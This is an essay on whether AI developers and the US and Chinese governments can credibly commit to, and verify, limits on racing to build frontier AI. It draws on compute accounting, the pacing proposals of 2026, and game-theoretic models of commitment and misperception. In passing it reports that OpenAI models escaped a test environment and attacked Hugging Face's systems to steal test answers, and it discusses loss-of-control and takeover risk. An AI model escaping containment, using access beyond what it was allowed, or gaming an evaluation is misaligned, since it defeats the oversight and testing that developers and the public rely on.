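# Proving Restraint in AI Development: Credible Commitments and the Verification of Agreements Not to Race

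## What an agreement not to race would limit, and where matters stand

In an agreement not to race in artificial intelligence (AI), companies or governments agree to limit how fast they advance their most capable AI systems, provided that their rivals do the same. Racing means advancing AI faster than a company or government would choose to if it knew its rivals were holding back. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of advance, which need not mean halting development. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, have no such agreement. Much of the difficulty is that each side would need evidence that the other was keeping its word, and what evidence would be enough depends on exactly what they had promised.

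### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Making one requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, linked in data centres so that they work as one machine. Analysts usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) that would give the same performance.

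Training creates the model. The chips process a large amount of text, code and other data, predict what comes next, and after each error slightly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer. Training and inference overlap. During reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference done for the purpose of training. AI agents that carry out AI research also run as inference, on the same hardware as an ordinary chatbot.

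The word "compute" covers both the processing capacity of the chips and the total calculation they perform. The size of a training run is a number of FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and a rule of thumb gives it for the main phase of training:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so training this model would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, about as much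 as 35,000 to 40,000 American homes.

Most proposals regulate compute because it is easier to track than algorithms or data. People can carry algorithms in their heads and copy data in seconds. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, need a building and a large power supply, and depend on a few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold permits stronger models every year.

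### What racing means for a company and for a state

Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, describes a collective action problem among both companies and states in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. A company that delays a release, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability may give its competitors an immediate advantage, in an industry where models are expensive to build and several firms are moving toward stock market listings. States are competing for national power, and Reddy points to American export controls on advanced chips as an effort to keep a lead over China.

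Competition between companies and competition between countries also reinforce each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to slow its own companies, and an agreement among companies in one country would not bind foreign rivals.

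### Four things the parties could agree to

Under the mildest agreement, the parties tell each other about every training run above a stated size but remain free to carry it out. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, has to establish only that no run above that size went unreported. It need not know what the resulting model can do. The prover, the party being checked, gains little by hiding a run, because the run is allowed.

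A cap on training compute forbids runs above some number of FLOP, so the verifier must establish each run's total. This is harder than reading one meter, because a developer could spread a run over several sites, or stop it below the limit and later resume from the saved parameters under another name. The parties would also have to decide whether a run's total should include, for example, the compute that another model used to write the training data.

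Limits on capabilities, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, come closest to addressing what people fear. The parties might agree not to build models that can do certain things, or to restrict how far AI systems may design their own successors. The verifier has to establish what the developer's models can do, including those it never releases, and what the developer's own agents are working on. Chip records help little, because an agent that improves a training algorithm can look the same from the outside as one that fixes a bank's software.

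Under a full halt, nobody trains frontier models. The rule is simple to state and any large run breaks it, but the verifier must also find small secret programmes, which gain more when everyone else has stopped. If existing models stay in service, the verifier must also distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. The four therefore cannot be neatly ranked by difficulty. A halt that switched the chips off might well be easier to check than a capability limit that left them running, because an idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat.

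### Commitment, monitoring, verification and enforcement

A commitment is a promise to follow agreed rules. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the party is following the rules. Enforcement is what the other parties do if it isn't. Suppose a data centre's operator reports that it is running inference for customers. Collecting power readings from the site is monitoring, concluding that they fit the report is verification, and refusing to sell the operator more chips after a false report is enforcement. Any of the four can fail while the others work. For example, good sensors are of little use if the parties never agreed what counts as a breach, and proving a breach changes nothing if nobody is willing to respond.

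In a check based on chips, the prover first declares which chips it has and what work they do. The verifier then needs answers to three questions:

1. Is the declared work what the prover says it is? An operator might label a training run as customer service, or understate its size.
2. Do the known chips do anything else? Every declared job may be genuine while spare capacity, or hours missing from the log, go to a job that the operator left out.
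3. Are there chips that nobody declared? Perfect records from every known site reveal nothing about an unknown one.

An honest answer to one of these questions does not make up for a gap in another, and the size of the gap matters a good deal. On the assumptions used above, 5,000 hidden H100s would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 50,000 would need about 58 days. A verifier that can rule out 50,000 hidden chips but not 5,000 still gives the other side more than a year of warning, at least for a run of that size. None of the three answers establishes what a model can do, so some proposals add people inside the companies to the instruments around the chips.

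### The companies' proposals

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*, the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI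 Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, not a pause. In the terms set out above, they asked for the means of monitoring and verification and left the commitment for later.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic had more capable agents carried it out. An extra year or two for safety research, Amodei argued, could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

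- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

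Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the evaluators, which opens a company to scrutiny but doesn't limit how fast it develops AI. Reddy reports that around the UN General Assembly later that month, Amodei also said Anthropic would slow its development.

By November the plan had become an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems taking over the design of their successors), and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits would be among the restrictions on automated research, which are the hardest to check from chip records. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China.

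### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Neither government took up the idea of slowing down. The Trump administration explicitly rejected it and stressed the race with China, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of reporting by the American outlet Axios. The Chinese foreign ministry rebutted the American companies' call in the same week and warned against spreading panic. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China says it takes safety seriously but opposes measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A limit that keeps countries in their current positions favors the leader, and Amodei's wish to keep the export controls can only add to China's suspicion of such limits.

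Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue about AI. On 20 September Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York, and Bessent then announced that the two sides had formalised the US-China AI Dialogue and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent proposed an "incident line" between the governments, to be followed by shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Later that month in Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed both the dialogue and the incident line. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI...* (2026), counts the September talks as the dialogue's first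 session and places them under the two countries' trade consultations.

An incident line would let one government quickly tell the other that, for example, an intrusion came from a runaway agent rather than a deliberate attack. It would cover accidents but not training runs, and the caller's word would be the only evidence. The governments still have details to settle. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

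Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent gave the most specific result on AI the next day, when he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved...* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Of the four parts of an agreement, this one has only the commitment. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip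 row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

It is less clear whether the dialogue itself has reconvened. Bessent had said that the two sides would use a session in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, then reported that both sides had confirmed the next session for the 27th, evidently of November, eight days after the leaders' meeting. Neither government appears to have published any result from it by early December. Nothing they have announced so far would require notice of a training run or limit one.

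## Why a promise not to race changes little by itself

Suppose Washington and Beijing announced that neither would allow a training run above some size. The announcement would give each government little help in deciding whether to act on the other's word, because a government that meant to keep racing would announce the same thing. AI companies face the same difficulty with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

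### Why parties that want a deal may not get one

The standard account of this difficulty comes from the study of war. War is costly, so some division of whatever is in dispute should exist that both states prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both states but isn't trusted because at least one will later have reason to break it.

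Private information is enough to make a promise useless if the promise requires no sacrifice. In Fearon's model, a state can announce, without sacrificing anything, how hard it would resist a demand. If its rival believed such announcements, every state would claim to be resolute, whether it was or not. The rival therefore learns nothing from them and makes the demand it would have made anyway. A statement that one is not racing is equally uninformative if it requires no sacrifice.

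The commitment problem remains even when the parties understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. A government can enforce a promise not to race among companies in its own country by passing a law, but two governments have no authority above them to enforce one between them.

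Fearon's analysis of preventive war is closer to the case of AI. A state that is about to grow stronger would like to promise that it won't exploit its strength, but once it is stronger it will demand more, and its weaker rival will have to give way. The rival may therefore attack now. It need not expect an attack later; it fears the peace it would have to accept. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p₂ its chance from the next period on. Let c be the rival's cost of fighting, measured against a total stake worth 1 per period, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. The rival attacks if

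δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With p₁ = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the right side is 0.01. If the rising state's chance of winning will go up to 0.56, the left side is 0.004, so the rival accepts the change. If it will jump to 0.8, the left side is 0.22, so the rival attacks. The rival's choice therefore depends on how big a shift in power it expects, and some people expect a very big one from AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

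A promise about how one will use a decisive lead is therefore worth less than a limit on acquiring it. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to limit its own new strength, since this may prevent an attack on it. A decisive lead also can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem, not a separate obstacle. The parties could draw lots for the prize, for instance, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

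### How likely detection must be

Two tables show what a promise does not change. A and B may be companies or countries, and each either restrains itself or races. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each side, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two parties, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to race. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Exchanging promises does not change these payoffs, so both still have reason to race.

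Detection can. Suppose both have agreed to restrain themselves and A considers cheating. With probability d, B finds out in time and goes back to racing, which leaves both with 1. There is no other penalty. A can expect

4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

from cheating, and 3 from keeping its word. Cheating stops paying once d exceeds 1/3, so even a rather poor verifier could hold this agreement together.

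Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 30, perhaps because the first developer of some system could dominate everyone else. Cheating is then worth 30 − 29d, which is worse than mutual restraint only when d is above 27/29, or about 93%. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing. As T grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If AI is a winner-take-all contest, as some people describe it, any agreement would therefore have to meet a very high standard.

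Much depends on whether a violation is detected in time. Breakout time is the period between the start of a violation and the point at which it yields a decisive or irreversible gain. A violation discovered after that point counts as undetected in this calculation, however solid the proof.

### Repetition helps until a lead becomes permanent

Rivals usually meet again, which gives each of them something to lose by cheating. Suppose A and B play the game in the first table repeatedly in six-month rounds, and learn after each round what the other did. If either cheats, both race from then on. The cheater gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, cheating brings no net gain when δ is at least 1/3, a threshold that even impatient parties could meet.

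But this assumes that the cheated party can still race on equal terms. Fearon's gunslingers can't be saved by repetition, because the one who trusted too much may be dead. We can add this to the arithmetic. Let w be the chance that one round of cheating produces a permanent lead, so that the cheat goes on collecting 4 in every round. Restraint then pays only if

δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/3

With w at one half, δ must be at least 2/3. With w above two thirds, no amount of patience is enough.

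For most product releases, w is probably small, since companies often overtake one another. It could be much larger for systems that automate AI research, where one lead might help a company build the next. Nobody has a good estimate of w. The history of repeated dealings between the same rivals is therefore an uncertain guide, because it mostly reflects the period when catching up was still possible.

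### When both sides would rather hold back

Changing a single payoff produces a different game. Let racing alone be worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the other goes hungry. Neither party wants to race if the other holds back, but a party that expects its rival to race should race too. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when q is at least 1/2. Evidence in this game only has to reassure each party that the other is likely enough to hold back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to deter cheating.

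Beliefs about danger can determine whether racing alone beats mutual restraint, and therefore which game the parties are in. In the earlier example, the winner gets a prize of 30. If there is a probability r that it instead loses control of what it has built, a disaster worth −100, racing alone is worth 30 − 130r. This falls below 3, the value of mutual restraint, once r exceeds about 21%. A government that puts the risk at 10% would then want to cheat on a treaty, while one that puts it at 30% would want to keep it, even if both had the same chips and signed the same text.

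Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which even the winner does worse than under mutual restraint. They assume, as people who want the United States to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. On those assumptions, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres or steal the model. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Its capabilities would probably have to grow very fast to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions.

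Katzke and Futerman's example gives each side a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. Their table seems to swap the other two payoffs, since it makes restraint the best choice whatever the other side does. Their argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With those values, restraint has the higher expected payoff once the chance that the rival is cooperating exceeds 1/9. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that enforcement would hardly be necessary.

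The argument is strongest against its intended target, someone who accepts the military premise and infers that a race is unavoidable. It is weaker as a description of how governments will behave, because it holds only if leaders believe in the dangers and believe that their counterparts do too. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States would build superintelligence in that case, but would hold back if verification brought the 20% below 10%.

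The argument also fits companies less well than states. A company earns money from each step toward superintelligence, so it may prefer racing while others hold back for quite some time before the dangers outweigh the profits.

Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a pure stag hunt, since talking should solve it. If both governments knew they were in one, a promise not to race might be nearly enough. But a government with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would make the same promise, so each side has to judge which game the other is playing and may get it wrong.

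### A promise with a penalty attached

Parties can also agree in advance to be punished if they break their word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between pairs of developers for a large prize. At each step, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses all its winnings. In a population of 100 developers, the less successful tend to copy the more successful, and the paper calculates which strategies would become common.

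With a speed advantage of s, the outcome depends on where the probability of disaster falls:

- Above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% when s is 1.5, developers choose safety without any prompting.
- Below 1 − 1/s, or about 33%, developers as a group earn more by skipping precautions.
- In between, all would earn more if all were careful, but competition leads them to skip precautions anyway.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both members of a pair make it. A developer that keeps its pledge can punish a partner that breaks it by slowing the partner down, but this also slows the punisher. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Developers who never pledged go unpunished. For part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge, punish a partner that cheats, and skip precautions when the partner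 won't pledge. Voluntary pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in this range more than punishment alone did, and they left developers free to skip precautions where the risk was low. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers who pledged and then cheated survived.

The model is evidence for pledges with penalties, but it assumes much of what is in doubt between AI powers. Violations in the model are visible as soon as a round ends, while a secret training run might go undetected for months. The model also assumes that the punisher can reliably slow the cheater down, but Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten. A disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. Because only the developers' welfare counts, skipping precautions can be the best outcome in the model when the chance of disaster is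 30%.

### Can the leader slow down alone?

If promises are this weak, perhaps the leader should slow down without waiting for one. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should do so. The group puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered, so it expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. American companies could spend some of that year on safety and speed up again if China came close.

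Poor security strengthens the argument, because American companies can't yet keep out a determined state's hackers, and racing ahead might soon give China the same capabilities. Slowing down while quickly improving security could even give the United States a larger lead later. As an illustration, the group supposes a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and around 40% if the United States regulates alone while staying ahead of China.

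This is a fair objection to the payoff tables. They give 0 to whoever restrains itself alone, as though the loss were immediate, but a leader with some slack can hold back for a time and still return to the race. It is hard to know when to return. The group's estimate of the lead spans a factor of two, and the figure of one year depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. If they didn't rely on it at all, the lead would be four months, and a six-month pause would leave the United States two months behind. If the lead is a year, the United States would still be ahead after the same pause. Washington would have to find out which estimate is right by watching Chinese models, and a developer could keep its best model unreleased. Using the lead to slow down safely therefore requires some of the same monitoring as a treaty, and the lead runs out either way. AI Futures Project expects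 domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so, and an international agreement to gain years and potentially decades.

A developer that plans to use its lead for safety also has a reason to build up that lead first. Amodei concedes this tension in Anthropic's strategy, which is to set an example on safety that other companies feel pressure to match. The example has more influence if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy induces others to race to superintelligence too, and that the safety standard they are racing towards is still far too low.

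### What became of the companies' pause pledges

Anthropic once made a promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the policy later changed.

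| Date | Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Keeps the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; makes the tests less prescriptive and extends the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops the commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires security at the current level to withstand sophisticated insiders |
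| February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy and replaces the unilateral pause with commitments that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Adds that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the threshold for automated research again |

Anthropic says it rewrote its pledge because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the pledge before it was tested because it could see that keeping it might require too great a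 sacrifice.

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay, both for models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case where the pressure to race is greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies, which limits the use of any promise that depends on what competitors do.

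*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now discount the safety commitments of every AI company. In its defence, Anthropic published the change with its reasons and had always described the policy as open to revision, but that offers little reassurance to a rival deciding whether to slow down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

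The companies have nevertheless held back at times without any agreement. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting, though consensus might be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

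Anthropic went further on 30 November, this time without a security incident forcing it to act. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called significant given the competition among American companies. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research continues and that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

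In a strict prisoner's dilemma nobody would do any of this, so the companies evidently place some value on caution for its own sake, or on being seen as cautious. But six weeks is a small concession compared with a limit that might have to last for years. Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient. Anthropic alone decides when its delay ends, and a competitor that never saw the original training schedule cannot easily tell a deliberate six-week delay from an ordinary one.

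## How misreading a rival feeds a race

Governments judge a rival largely by what they can see it do, such as building data centres, buying chips, hiring researchers and issuing rules. A frightened government and an ambitious one might both do all of these things. If each side mistakes the other's fear for ambition, both may race even though neither wanted to.

### Why defensive steps look aggressive

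The political scientist Jervis (1978) described the underlying problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon aimed at itself. Jervis thought the British were right that the German fleet was meant for use against them, but that they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

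Jervis traces such mistakes to two linked failures of empathy. A government knows that its own arms are defensive and assumes its rival knows this too. If the rival objects or arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must have hostile plans. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson implied that Soviet fear of NATO was proof of guilt. He told senators that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

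In the spiral model, which Jervis developed in the 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, one state arms out of fear, its rival sees hostility and arms too, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fear. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. This is partly because threatening acts are dramatic, while cooperative ones can look like nothing happening. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for instance, made little impression in Washington. An AI company that decides not to start a training run has the same difficulty getting its restraint noticed.

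The danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: even satisfied states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may still find a way to be safe |
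| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but there is some warning | Doubly stable |

A state that builds only fortresses reassures its neighbours, because fortresses cannot be used to invade anyone. Little in AI is so clearly defensive. The owner of a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair their own systems or break into other people's, and a data centre built for commercial customers can also train a frontier model. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work identically. That puts AI in the top row of the table.

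Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people) would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly fear that a rival is about to gain this ability, they may still attack to prevent it.

### Trusting a rival that is cheating

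A government can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival's ambitions. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that fear and grievance cause wars, and they believed Hitler's complaints were limited and legitimate. Jervis remarks that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the existing order, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and the policy helped to destroy Europe.

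In the deterrence model, concessions convince an aggressor that the other side is weak, so it demands more and may later ignore a serious warning. This model recommends threats, which can stop an aggressor but feed a spiral. The spiral model recommends reassurance, which can stop a spiral but encourages an aggressor. Jervis therefore thought the long argument between the models' supporters was mostly about the intentions of particular states.

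Worsening relations alone do not show which model applies. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The pattern resembled a spiral, but Japan did want to dominate China and the United States was unwilling to allow it. In Jervis' view, the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict.

Better evidence comes from behaviour that would differ between a frightened rival and an expansionist one. The MIT OpenCourseWare course memo *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* suggests asking whether the rival wants more than it admits, whether it considers its own demands legitimate, and whether a concession would make it easier for the rival to take more later. Conceding a lead in AI might well make it easier, so a large concession is a risky way to test a rival's intentions. A small one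 that can be withdrawn is safer. For example, a government could delay one training run by a few weeks, show the rival that it had done so, and see whether the rival did the same.

Arming beyond any plausible defensive need is another clue to aggressive intent. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His reasoning was sound in that case, but Jervis warns that such reasoning is often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look and therefore how much defence others think they need.

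### How much a piece of evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this more precise. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly racing. It then learns that the rival is building a large new data centre. It believes that a racing rival would build one with 90% probability, and that a rival that wasn't racing would do so with 70% probability, because it would still want AI for its economy. The new estimate is

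(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%

The data centre may make alarming headlines, but it should hardly change the government's mind.

Now suppose instead that inspectors visit the rival and find nothing wrong. Their inspection would miss a real violation 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The 30% estimate then falls to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%

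If the government had already raised its estimate of the chance of racing to 36% because of the data centre, the clean inspection would lower it to about 10%. Evidence helps only if it would differ between racers and non-racers. A clean inspection is five times as likely if the rival is honest. The data centre is only about 1.3 times as likely if the rival is racing, and sharper pictures of the building would not improve that ratio.

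Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same inspection. A government that initially saw a 70% chance that its rival was secretly racing would still see a 32% chance after an inspection found no violations. A government that thinks its rival can hide 90% of violations from inspectors would lower its estimate only from 30% to 28%. If it expects the rival to fool any inspector, no inspection can reassure it.

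### The German bomb, the missile gap and Iraq

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission. The following August, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that a powerful new bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany did have a uranium programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the programme remained a modest research effort. That same year the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

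An Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly attributes the project's choice of speed over safety to American uncertainty about German progress. It also quotes Einstein's 1947 remark to *Newsweek* that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. The original fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the project had acquired other purposes by the time the evidence arrived, so correcting the mistake did not end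 it.

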